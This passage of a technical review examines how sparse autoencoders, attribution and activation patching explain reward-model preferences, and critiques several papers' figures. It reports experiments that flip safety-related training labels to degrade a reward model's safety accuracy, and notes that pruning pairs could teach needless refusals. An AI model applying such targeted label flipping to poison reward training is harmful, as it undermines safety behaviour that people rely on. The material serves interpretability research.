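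Some researchers bypass the encoder and search for a few dictionary directions that add up to the vector. This avoids the offsets, but Mayne and colleagues point out that when two directions are nearly opposite, a change could still be represented as either less of one or more of the other. They suggest subtracting encodings to fix both problems but did not test this.

The drawback of their remedy is that each difference contains two reconstruction errors. Suppose the hidden states have length 100, each error has length 10, and Δ has length 15. If the errors are unrelated, their difference has length about 14, nearly as long as Δ. An SAE that reconstructs single responses well can therefore miss most of the difference between two of them. If it makes similar errors on both responses, much of the error cancels, so the error on Δ is worth measuring directly.

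### Subtracting encodings in a reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, subtracted encodings to find features related to safety. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, starting from Llama models with one and three billion parameters. They then trained an SAE on hidden states from three quarters of the way through the reward model, using first 100 million tokens of general web text and then the last token of each sentence in the safety data. The SAE has 16,384 features and keeps the 64 most active.

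To rank the features, Shi and colleagues added up each feature's strength over all chosen responses and, separately, over all rejected ones. If H_i⁺ and H_i⁻ are the two totals for feature i, its contrast is

s_i = (H_i⁺ − H_i⁻) / (H_i⁺ + H_i⁻ + C),

where C is the average of H_i⁺ + H_i⁻ over all features. The constant keeps rare features from dominating the ranking. With C = 100, a common feature with totals of 900 and 300 gets 600/1,300, or 0.46, while a rare one with totals of 3 and 1 gets 2/104, or 0.02. Without C, both would get 0.5.

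A feature can have a high contrast without being relevant to safety. For example, it might track commas, if chosen responses use more of them. Shi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate the top features for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5, and kept 32 features with the highest rating. On a random sample of 500 features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80 per cent of the time and never differed from it by more than two points.

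The method uses the 32 features to compute a safety score for each training pair. For each response, it adds the strengths of the features with positive contrast, subtracts those with negative contrast, and divides by the number of tokens. The pair's score is the chosen response's result minus the rejected one's. The score uses an earlier layer and sums strengths from the ends of sentences throughout the text, so it isn't a breakdown of the Δ that the reward head receives.

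### Flipping and removing training pairs

If the safety scores identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety, reversing the labels of the highest-scoring pairs should mainly harm its performance on safety. Shi and colleagues reversed between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the labels, trained new reward models on the altered data, and tested them on RewardBench. For comparison, they also reversed the labels of pairs chosen at random or by the reward model's score gap. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

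| Model and selection of pairs | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 0.5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| 1B, score gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
| 1B, SAFER | 83.1 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| 3B, random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 90.2 | 84.6 |
| 3B, score gap | 93.2 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 54.5 |
| 3B, SAFER | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

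With no labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy was 92.3 on Safety and 89.4 on Chat, and the larger model's was 94.9 and 89.1. Flipping 0.5 per cent of the labels, about 510 pairs, lowered the smaller model's Safety accuracy by nine points when SAFER chose the pairs, but did not lower it when they were chosen at random. Choosing pairs by score gap also reduced Safety accuracy, but it nearly destroyed the models' performance on Chat, so the features evidently capture something narrower than the score gap does.

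Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler method on the one-billion-parameter model, asking GPT-4o-mini which pairs matter for safety. Flipping 5 per cent of the labels, chosen using its ratings, left the Safety score at 91.9 and lowered the Chat score to 76.8, so the SAE features were much better at finding influential safety pairs.

The other test removed the pairs with the lowest safety scores, on the theory that they are mislabelled or teach unsafe behaviour. Removing 4 per cent of the data raised Safety only slightly, from 92.3 to 94.2 on the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 on the larger one, or about 14 and 12 more correct pairs out of 740. SAFER beat both other selection methods at every removal rate from 2 to 10 per cent, usually by one or two points. But some of its accuracies differ by up to about a point between the paper's tables. Several, unlike those for random removal, do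 not correspond to a whole number of test pairs, so they may be averages over several runs.

Some of the low-scoring pairs look like good training data. In one, with a safety score of −1.39, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story", the chosen response gives writing advice, and the rejected one refuses because poisoning is harmful. In another, with a score of −3.94, the chosen response explains how to make an animated image from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use, and the rejected one refuses. Removing pairs like these could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals. Separate accuracies for the harmless requests in RewardBench's Safety category would show whether this happened.

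The method does not depend much on its exact settings. On the smaller model, flipping 5 per cent of the labels lowered Safety to 71.8 per cent with features from the default layer, and to between 63 and 80 per cent with features from other layers. Using 64 features instead of 32 lowered it to 65.7 per cent. Fine-tuning the SAE on safety data mattered most when few labels changed. Flipping 0.5 per cent of the labels lowered Safety to 83.1 per cent with the fine-tuned SAE, but only to 91.1 per cent with one trained only on web text.

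### Changing a feature and measuring the score

The flipping experiments show that the features identify influential training pairs, but not that the features affect the score in the model Shi and colleagues took them from, because each altered dataset was used to train a new model. Testing for that effect requires changing a feature and running the same model again.

Shi and colleagues did this for one feature, which is active on refusals and on text that discourages violence. Multiplying its strength by five raised the chosen responses' scores by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs, but by only 0.02 in 20 pairs of ordinary chat. So the feature affects the score. The chat result shows only that the feature is mostly inactive in ordinary chat, because multiplying a strength of zero by five changes nothing. It doesn't show what would happen to the score if the feature were active there.

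Researchers ran a larger experiment of this kind in 2024 on a preference model (another name for a reward model) built from GPT-J, an older language model. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features on each of six layers and looked at the 2,000 pairs with the largest differences in score. Using an approximation that needs little compute, they picked the 300 features that seemed to matter most. They then removed these features one at a time and scored both responses again.

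In one pair, removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the chosen response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response's score stayed the same because the feature wasn't active there, so the gap grew by 1.23. Scoring both responses matters because a feature that is equally active on both can change each score a lot without changing the gap. Other features lowered the score for web addresses and repeated text, or raised it when the assistant thanked the user.

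The researchers then tested these features on responses they wrote themselves. Removing the matching features usually closed only part of the gap in scores. For example, when they removed the features for web addresses, responses with made-up addresses still scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Several features may contribute to the same gap, or the score may depend on things the SAE doesn't capture. Because the researchers focused on the largest gaps, they could also have missed features that decide close comparisons.

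### Counting features, and building them into the model

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) count how often a feature is active instead of adding up its strength. If a feature is active on 60 per cent of the chosen responses and 20 per cent of the rejected ones, its frequency difference is 0.4. The method keeps the 128 features with the largest positive differences and the 128 with the largest negative ones. Counting prevents a few extreme responses from dominating, but it misses differences in strength. For example, a feature that is active on every response but twice as strong on the chosen ones has a frequency difference of zero.

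SparseRM then takes the dot product of each hidden state with the 256 directions and trains a small neural network to turn these numbers into a score. Trained on only 1,000 labelled pairs, it was the most accurate of the reward models that Liu, Li and colleagues compared on questions about truthfulness, and it beat most of them on two safety datasets. But its hidden states come from ordinary language models with public SAEs, so its features show what distinguishes the chosen responses in the data rather than what an existing reward model rewards.

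Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the SAE part of the reward model. Their model, SARM, drops the second half of a Llama model's layers, passes the last token's hidden state through an SAE encoder, and computes the score directly from the feature strengths:

r = Σ w_i f_i, where w_i is a learned weight for feature i.

For a preference pair, the score gap is then exactly Σ w_i (f_i(h_c) − f_i(h_r)), with no reconstruction error, because the score doesn't use a reconstruction. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the gap. Changing a feature's weight affects only the scores of texts on which that feature is active, which makes the model convenient to correct.

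This approach explains a new model rather than one already in use. The layers below the SAE continue to change during reward training while the encoder stays fixed, so a feature can come to mean something different from what it meant when the SAE was trained. Zhang and colleagues correctly wait until after reward training to name the features.

### Training an SAE on differences

An SAE trained on difference vectors avoids both problems that Mayne and colleagues found. Its inputs resemble its training data, and its features can have negative strengths. If a feature stands for "uses emojis", a strength of 2 means that the first response uses more emojis, and −2 means that the second one does.

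Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained SAEs of this kind on seven preference datasets. They ran each response through text-embedding-3-small, a general-purpose OpenAI model that turns text into a vector, and subtracted one response's vector from the other's. Because these vectors don't come from a reward model, the SAE features describe the data, and a particular reward model may not reward the same qualities.

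The dictionaries are tiny, with 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active on each pair. Larger dictionaries produced more redundant features and hardly improved predictions. The SAE is trained without the preference labels, so its features only describe how the responses differ, as principal components do. A logistic regression then uses the labels to estimate how each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

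The same quality can help in one dataset and hurt in another. A few of the estimates follow.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
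| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The sustainability result shows why researchers should read the pairs behind a feature. Most of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically left or centre, so hostility to environmentalism probably does not explain the result. When Movva and colleagues read examples, they found that the prompts usually had nothing to do with sustainability. The annotators were probably rejecting off-topic answers. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to give lower scores to any mention of sustainability, even when it is relevant.

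The SAE's features keep much of the information about preferences. Movva and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a three-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The features kept 84 per cent of the embeddings' advantage over guessing, so most of the shortfall relative to the reward model comes from the embeddings rather than the SAE.

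Movva and colleagues removed most questions with objectively right answers, such as those about mathematics and coding, because text embeddings probably contain little information about whether an answer is correct. Their method would therefore be a poor way to explain how a reward model ranks RewardBench's reasoning pairs.

As in SAFER, the features can also guide changes to the training labels. The refusal feature in LMArena is most active on pairs where one response correctly refuses a toxic request and the other complies, and annotators mostly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the highest values for this feature and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 was 46.2 per cent, compared with a reported 8.9 per cent for the base model and 25 per cent for guessing. Performance on the other parts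 stayed about the same.

They also found individual differences in Community Alignment, the dataset where the personal terms in Reward Basis Decomposition had added nothing measurable. By their estimate, about 18 per cent of annotators prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, although most strongly prefer lists. Fitting a personal weight for this feature, from 16 conversations per person, raised the AUC on held-out conversations by about 0.011. The gain is small and comes from people who had labelled many conversations. It may have been detectable because the fit estimates only one number per person, along a direction chosen in advance as one people disagree about.

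None of the studies described here trained an SAE on difference vectors from a reward model. Eldagla and colleagues trained one on the Skywork model's hidden states, but on both responses of each pair separately. The experiment would be straightforward, since extracting the vectors takes little compute. The SAE's features would describe the differences that the reward model represents, including any that a general text embedding leaves out, and one could use the reward head to compute their exact effect on the score.

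### Comparing dictionary directions with w

For an SAE trained on the hidden state that the reward head receives, the effect of each feature follows from the weights. Nadaf substitutes the SAE's reconstruction into the formula for the score, which gives

r ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i) + w·b_d + b.

The number w·d_i is the amount that the score changes when feature i becomes one unit stronger, with the rest of the hidden state held fixed. It requires no text and no forward pass. For a preference pair, the constants cancel, and adding the reconstruction errors makes the formula exact:

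r_c − r_r = Σ (f_i(h_c) − f_i(h_r)) (w·d_i) + w·(e_c − e_r).

In the toy example, each dictionary direction lies along one of the coordinate axes. With the reward head w = (2, −1, 0) from the first worked example, the three values of w·d_i are 2, −1 and 0. The feature differences were (1, 0, −3), so the score gap is 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. Feature 3 differs the most but adds nothing to the gap because w·d_3 is 0. Encoding Δ directly would have given feature 2 a contribution of 3 × (−1) = −3, even though the chosen response scores 2 points higher.

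Ranking features by w·d_i alone can be misleading because it ignores how much each feature differs between responses. A feature with w·d_i = 0.5 that typically differs by 0.1 changes the gap by 0.05, while one with w·d_i = 0.02 that typically differs by 10 changes it by 0.2. Multiplying w·d_i by the feature's actual difference accounts for this, and it also handles near-duplicate features correctly. If the chosen response activates one refusal feature and the rejected response activates a slightly different one, both features show large differences, as if the responses had little in common. But the features' directions are nearly the same, so their contributions to the gap nearly cancel.

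The error term is the part of the gap that the features leave unexplained. If a pair has a gap of 4.5 and the feature contributions add up to 1.5, the features explain a third of the gap, however convincing their names are.

Some researchers instead use the cosine between d_i and w, which must be judged against the size of the dictionary. One random direction typically has a cosine of ±0.016 with w, but the largest cosine among 16,384 random directions would be about 0.06. A feature with a cosine of 0.06 may therefore be aligned with w only by chance.

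The formula holds only for the state that the head receives, so it doesn't apply to an SAE at an earlier layer, such as SAFER's. The trade-off is that hidden states near the end of a model may be harder to reconstruct. In the 2024 experiments on GPT-J, the SAE for the deepest of the six layers had a very large reconstruction error. Nadaf's library can calculate w·d_i, but the paper lists no SAE results among its experiments.

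### How features get their names

The features an SAE learns are directions without labels, so someone has to work out what each one means. The usual method is to collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. SAFER and SARM use GPT-4o for this. Movva and colleagues adapted the method to differences by showing five pairs of responses with large values of a feature to GPT-5 and asking what most clearly distinguishes the two responses.

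A name based on the strongest examples may not fit the rest, so Movva and colleagues test each name on 300 other pairs where the feature is active. A second language model uses only the name to decide which response has more of the named quality, and they keep the feature if these decisions correlate significantly with its strength. This catches names that are simply wrong, but a weak correlation is enough to pass. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, the threshold is about 0.18, at which the name accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the feature, so the size of the correlation is more informative than whether the feature passed.

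SAFER's published examples show how a feature's description can obscure its role. The top-ranked feature, number 1472, has a contrast of 0.59, so it is more active on the chosen, safer responses. Yet GPT-4o describes it as promoting or engaging in harmful or discriminatory material. Conversely, feature 11702 is listed among the features linked to unsafe responses, but GPT-4o describes it as avoiding harm and promoting respect. These mismatches possibly arise because refusals often mention the harm in question, so a feature for a topic can be active on both kinds of response. The description indicates the topic and the contrast indicates which responses have more of it, but neither measures the feature's effect on the score.

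*From Weights to Words* names the dimensions first and then finds a direction for each. It gives a language model pairs of options and asks for reasons to choose each one. The model condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as conciseness or emotional resonance, and then judges which option in a pair has more of each. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the judgements into scores for every option on each dimension. A regression then finds the direction that best predicts those scores from the vectors of a frozen text embedding model. The method uses neither an SAE nor a reward model, but the last step would work on any model's hidden states.

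When each direction starts from a name, it is guaranteed to have a meaning, but together the directions may miss much of how the options differ. For responses from language models, 15 named directions captured 6 per cent of the variation in the difference vectors, about a seventh of what the first 15 principal components captured. For moral dilemmas, 10 named directions captured 15 per cent, more than half of what the principal components captured.

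The named directions capture less variation than principal components, but this needn't hurt predictions. In two studies of about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, each participant made 20 choices. The method then fitted a preference model to each person using only the named directions. It was more accurate than with random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on moral dilemmas and 6.8 on films. Principal components did no better than the named directions on films and somewhat worse on moral dilemmas.

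Some participants could also confirm or remove the model's statements about their preferences, such as a liking for emotional films. This feedback raised accuracy by another 4.5 points for moral dilemmas. It didn't measurably change accuracy for films, but participants clearly preferred the summaries of their tastes made with their feedback to those made without it.

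## Tracing the difference through layers and testing it by patching

The methods so far describe how two responses differ at one layer, usually the last, but not which parts of the network produce the difference. To find those parts, researchers can follow the difference through the layers while the model runs as usual, or change one part's output and measure how the score responds. Nadaf tried both on two reward models, and the two methods identified different parts of the network, although some of the disagreement probably comes from how the experiment lined up the two responses.

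### Projecting each layer onto w

Researchers who study language models often apply a model's final layer to hidden states from earlier layers, to see which next token each layer favours. This is the logit lens. Nadaf's library does the same for reward models, with w in place of the final layer. If x_c(ℓ) and x_r(ℓ) are the residual streams of the chosen and rejected responses after layer ℓ, at the last token, the library computes

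D(ℓ) = w·(x_c(ℓ) − x_r(ℓ))

for every layer. The resulting curve shows how the difference along w builds up with depth.

Later layers still transform the residual stream, so D(ℓ) at a middle layer isn't a score gap. Suppose w = (1, 0) and the two responses differ by (0, 4) at a middle layer, so D is 0. If a later MLP adds half of the second coordinate to the first, the final difference is (2, 4) and D is 2. The middle-layer difference already contained what produced the final score gap, but not yet along w. Conversely, a middle-layer difference of (4, 0) gives D = 4, but a later layer may cancel most of it. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the same warning about the logit lens, because later layers can replace the token ranked highest at an early layer, and information the model needs may not appear among the top tokens.

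D only approximates the score gap, even at the last layer, because Nadaf leaves the final normalisation out of the projection. Nadaf reports that applying the normalisation at every layer hardly changes the depths given below.

### Where the difference appears

Nadaf traced about 695 RewardBench pairs through both Skywork's model and ArmoRM, and recorded the first layer at which D reaches half its final value. The table gives the depth of this layer as a fraction of the network, with the standard deviation across pairs.

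| Pairs | Skywork: halfway depth | Skywork: average gap | ArmoRM: halfway depth | ArmoRM: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (200) | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety (200) | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness (200) | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity (95) | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork's model, a depth of 0.90 is the 29th or 30th of 32 layers, so about half of the difference along w appears in the last few layers. Nadaf takes this as a sign of a single mechanism near the output and attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its prompt-dependent mix of 19 heads.

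A simpler explanation for the ArmoRM depths may be that small fluctuations in D cross the threshold early when the final difference is small. The halfway depth is where D first crosses half its final value. If D fluctuates by 0.02 in the middle layers, a pair with a final difference of 0.02 crosses its threshold of 0.01 early, but a pair with a final difference of 0.10 has a threshold of 0.05 and isn't affected. ArmoRM's categories fit this pattern exactly, with smaller average gaps matching earlier halfway depths. Four categories are too few to confirm the explanation, but requiring D to stay above the threshold in all later layers would test it. Using the average of ArmoRM's 19 heads as w may also distort its depths.

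Skywork's halfway depth is late, but its earlier layers may still separate good responses from bad ones along a direction at right angles to w. Fitting a new direction to the preference labels at each layer would test this. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) found that the effect of preference tuning on a language model was concentrated in the middle layers. A LASSO regression on activation distances at 16 layers kept only layer 8 as a predictor of how much the tuning helped, and the effect of patching also peaked there. However, the data were a small subset from one pair of models, and LASSO tends to keep only one of several correlated predictors, so neighbouring layers may matter too.

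Nadaf also compared the two reward models' curves on one pair per category and found correlations between 0.81 and 0.85. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any two curves that start near zero and rise towards the end will correlate strongly.

### Splitting the difference among the parts

The residual stream is a sum, so we can split the final difference along w among the parts that wrote it:

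w·(x_c − x_r) = Σ [w·(attn_c − attn_r) + w·(mlp_c − mlp_r)], with the sum running over the layers.

The starting vectors cancel because both conversations end with the same marker and Llama models don't add position information to the starting vector. That leaves 64 terms in a 32-layer model. Each term is the amount that one attention part or MLP adds directly to the difference, called its attribution.

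To split the score gap itself, we also have to account for the final normalisation. In *The Hydra Effect*, a study of language models, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) hold the normalisation factor at its value from the ordinary run, so the contributions add up exactly. Nadaf describes checking that the contributions sum to the model's own score, but without the normalisation they sum to w·x, which is generally a different number.

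Nadaf ranked the parts by the absolute size of their contributions to each pair. For both models and all three large categories, the last MLP was in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs. A part picked at random would be in the top ten for about 31 pairs. In Skywork's model, the next two most frequent parts were also late MLPs, each in the top ten for at least 186 pairs. The results were less uniform for ArmoRM, where the second most frequent part on safety pairs was the MLP in the 13th layer, which was in the top ten for 139 pairs.

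The same parts also ranked highest in every category in Skywork's model. Nadaf's overlap measure implies that any two categories shared at least nine of their top ten parts, compared with six to eight in ArmoRM.

The top-ten ranking doesn't show how much of the gap each part explains, and because it ignores signs, it can include parts that favour the rejected response. Attribution also measures only what a part writes along w at the last token. If a middle layer detects a false claim and records it at right angles to w, that layer's attribution for doing so is zero. All the attribution goes to the late MLP that converts this record into a lower score.

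### Patching one part at a time

Activation patching experimentally measures how much one part of the model, such as the attention part of layer 11, affects the score. We first run the model on the rejected response and save that part's output. We then run the model on the chosen response, replace the part's output with the saved one, and let the later layers compute from it. The patching effect is the drop in the chosen response's score. If the drop equals the score gap between the two responses, changing this one part is enough to remove the preference.

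The effect includes every change the substitution causes in later layers, whereas attribution includes only what the part adds directly. McGrath and colleagues call these the total effect and the direct effect. A toy model with two parts, A and then B, shows how much they can differ. Neither part adds anything on the rejected response, and the table shows two versions of B.

| What B does on the chosen response | Score gap | Attribution (A, B) | Patching effect (A, B) |
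|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels two thirds of what A adds along w | 1 | 3, −2 | 1, −2 |
| Converts A's output, at right angles to w, into 5 units along w | 5 | 0, 5 | 5, 5 |

In the first version, patching A removes both the 3 units that A adds and the 2 that B subtracts, so the score falls by only 1. In the second version, A has zero attribution, even though the whole gap depends on it. The two patching effects add up to 10, twice the gap, so patching effects, unlike attributions, aren't shares of the gap.

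For B, the two measures agree in both versions, because no later part can react to a change in B.

### The clash between the two measures

Nadaf patched all 64 parts for the first pair in each of three categories and computed the rank correlation between the absolute attributions and the absolute patching effects. A correlation of 1 means the two measures put the parts in the same order, and −1 means they put them in opposite orders.

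| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.60 for the last, 1.90 for the second-to-last and 0.91 for the third-to-last. But patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention part (6.09). On the correctness pair, attention parts in the middle layers had the largest patching effects, between 13 and 16.

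Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that other paths can make up for a lost late MLP but nothing downstream can recover what the early layers provide. This is plausible for the early layers. In the second toy version, too, all later processing depends on the first MLP, even though that MLP writes little along w itself.

However, redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the final normalisation and the reward head follow it, leaving no later layer to compensate. If its contribution differs by 5.60 between the two responses, then substituting its last-token output from the rejected response should lower the score by about that much, apart from some rescaling by the normalisation.

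The near-zero effect probably arises because the library copies outputs position by position, only up to the length of the shorter conversation. If the chosen conversation has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the substitution covers positions 0 to 199 and never reaches the last token, at position 299. The head takes only that token's state, so patching the last MLP has no effect. Patching an earlier part can still have an effect, because attention in later layers carries information from the altered tokens to the last one. Earlier parts have more layers after them in which this can happen. Copying by position would therefore tend to produce large effects in early layers and small ones in late layers, the opposite of the pattern in the attributions.

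Another possibility is that 5.60 is the last MLP's contribution to the chosen response alone, and that the MLP adds nearly as much to the rejected one. Exchanging the two outputs would then change little.

Copying by position may also inflate the early effects. The 57th token might be "museum" in one response and "the" in the other. After patching the first MLP, the residual stream at that position combines one word's starting vector with the MLP's output for another, and the same mismatch occurs throughout the response. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average gap for helpfulness pairs. Replacing the entire chosen response with the rejected one would lower the score by exactly the gap, so such a large effect suggests that the patch corrupted the hidden states instead of making them resemble those of the rejected response.

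Nadaf's library includes a tool for detecting abnormal states of this kind. It computes a patched output's Mahalanobis distance from ordinary outputs, which scales the deviation in each direction by the usual spread in that direction, and flags distances above 2. But these distances grow with the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary output typically has a distance of about 64, so the tool as defined would flag nearly everything.

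### What studies of language models add

McGrath and colleagues had compared the same two measures in a seven-billion-parameter language model that completed factual sentences. They substituted outputs from 15 other prompts, at the last token only, and averaged the results. As in Nadaf's experiment, the two measures often disagreed, and later layers did compensate. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the model's answer. But the measures correlated poorly everywhere except in the late layers, and they agreed best at the very end of the network, where Nadaf found a severe mismatch. This difference is another reason to suspect the alignment.

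Compensation need not be a reaction to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later parts oppose the earlier one all along, and that patching only makes this visible. They studied four language models that judged statements as true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict, and changed the signal in those neurons gradually. If λ is 1 for the neurons' ordinary value and −1 for their value on the opposite statement, the contribution of a later part to the verdict was approximately

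own + γλ,

where own and γ are constants for that part. A negative γ means that the part works against the signal, like B in the first toy version. Of 81 later parts, 52 had a negative γ and 16 a positive one, and the other 13 showed no reliable response. Ahmad and colleagues had selected parts with a visible link to words for truth or falsity, so these proportions may not hold in general.

Exchanging a part's outputs between two responses sets λ to −1, but setting an output to zero or to its average gives a λ that varies with the prompt. Two studies that use different patching methods can therefore report different effects for the same part simply because they removed different amounts of its signal.

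### How much the correlations show

The general conclusion that attribution can't replace patching follows from the algebra, and the language-model results support it. The particular correlations deserve much less weight because they come from one pair per category, and the two models aren't fully independent. The helpfulness correlation on Skywork has a p-value of 0.0002, but this treats 64 connected parts of one network as independent observations and doesn't show whether the correlation holds for other pairs. A few extreme parts can also change the result. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the rank correlation is 0.125, but the ordinary correlation is 0.42.

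The sample is probably small because patching is slow. Patching all 64 parts took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with about 10 seconds for attribution. Patching all 695 pairs would take two weeks per model on the same processor.

The last MLP is an easy place to test any patching code. Replacing its output at the chosen response's last token with its output at the rejected response's last token should have an effect that, after normalisation, matches the attribution. For earlier layers, copying position by position makes sense only if the responses line up. Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of statements that were identical except for the asserted fact. For a reward model, response pairs of equal length that differ in a few words would serve the same purpose.

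### Comparing neurons on the two responses

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, the source of the small neuron differences mentioned in connection with rounding, trained 54 reward models from small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 language models, some on helpfulness data, some on harmlessness data and some on both. If a_j is the activation of neuron j, a single unit inside an MLP, the root mean square difference between the two responses over n neurons is

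√( (1/n) Σ (a_j(chosen) − a_j(rejected))² ).

The averages were 0.0026 for the helpfulness models, 0.0082 for the harmlessness models and 0.0023 for the mixed ones. The 0.0082 figure is doubtful because the paper's values for the harmlessness models range from 0.0024 to 0.0048 and average 0.0036.

Whether these numbers are small depends on the size of a typical activation. A difference of 0.0036 is less than half of one per cent of an activation of 1, but about 70 per cent of an activation of 0.005. The difference between responses to unrelated prompts would also be a useful comparison, since it shows how large the difference gets when the texts have little in common.

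Averaging over all neurons can also hide a large change in a few. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 neurons differ by 0.04 and the rest don't differ at all. The root mean square difference is then 0.004, within the reported range, although the change in those 100 neurons might account for the whole score gap. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) avoids this problem by examining neurons individually. It finds those whose activations at the last token correlate most strongly with an unwanted property of the response.

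Neurons that are active on both responses can still affect the scores differently. The helpfulness and harmlessness study found evidence of this by comparing models instead of responses. About half of the neurons with the highest average activation were the same in the helpfulness and harmlessness models. When the researchers patched these shared neurons' activations from each specialised model into a mixed one, the two patches tended to change its accuracy on harmlessness tasks in opposite directions. On a scale from −1 for always opposite to 1 for always the same, agreement was −0.50, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with 0.09, which is weak evidence of conflict.

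## Pairs that differ in one attribute, and edits to the model

Pairs that match except for a few words make patching easier to interpret. They also make it easier to isolate one attribute, since ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways at once. A chosen response may be longer, better formatted, more confident and more accurate than the rejected one, and Δ combines these differences in a single vector. Averaging over more pairs doesn't separate these differences if they usually occur together.

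A researcher can instead write pairs of responses that differ only in the attribute of interest. For confidence, a pair might be "The bridge opened in 1932" and "I think the bridge may have opened around 1932". The concept direction is the average difference vector over many such pairs. Accidental differences tend to cancel in the average, while the intended one remains because it has the same sign in every pair.

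### How much an attribute adds to the score

The vector m_c is the average of h(with the attribute) − h(without it). As with a single pair, the dot product w·m_c is the average score gap between the two versions. Anyone could get this number by scoring the texts, without looking inside the model. The vector has other uses, such as comparing attributes or removing one from the reward head.

Researchers usually scale the vector to length 1, so that v = m_c / |m_c|. Then w·v is the change in score per unit of movement along v, and the average gap is w·v times |m_c|. As with SAE features, an attribute whose direction aligns with the head still has little effect on the score if the two versions differ little along v.

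Nadaf extracted six concept directions from each of two reward models and measured the cosine between each direction v and w. He then added αv to the hidden state, with α between −2 and 2, and fitted a dose-response line whose slope is the change in score per unit of α.

| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM: cosine | ArmoRM: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
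| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

### Why the dose-response lines are straight

On Skywork's model the lines are almost perfectly straight, and Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents the concept as a linear direction. But a linear head gives a straight line for any direction at all:

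w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v).

The slope is w·v, which equals the length of w times the cosine, so dividing each slope by its cosine should always give the same number. For Skywork, the results agree to within about 5 per cent. A random direction would also give a straight line, with a slope of about ±0.05.

This explanation works only if the direction is added at the end of the network. According to the paper's appendix, the library adds it to the last token's residual stream at a chosen layer, by default the final one. The paper doesn't state which layer the published slopes come from, but the nearly constant ratio suggests the final one, because after an earlier addition the remaining layers would transform each direction differently. The ratios still vary by more than rounding in the published figures can explain, possibly because the final normalisation comes between the addition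 and the head.

The dose-response test therefore gives almost no information beyond the cosine. It would be more informative to write versions of an answer with no hedges, one hedge, two hedges and so on, and check whether the hidden state moves along v in regular steps. Adding v at a middle layer would also be informative, because the reward would then not be guaranteed to change linearly with the amount of v added.

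ArmoRM's ratios vary more than twofold, from about 0.05 to 0.10. This is unsurprising, since the average of its 19 heads only approximates the direction that determines the score. Nadaf notes that ArmoRM's response is about 1 per cent the size of Skywork's, but much of that difference comes from the models' different units. One unit of helpfulness changes Skywork's score by 13 per cent of its average gap on helpfulness pairs, and ArmoRM's by 10 per cent of its own.

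### Different names for similar directions

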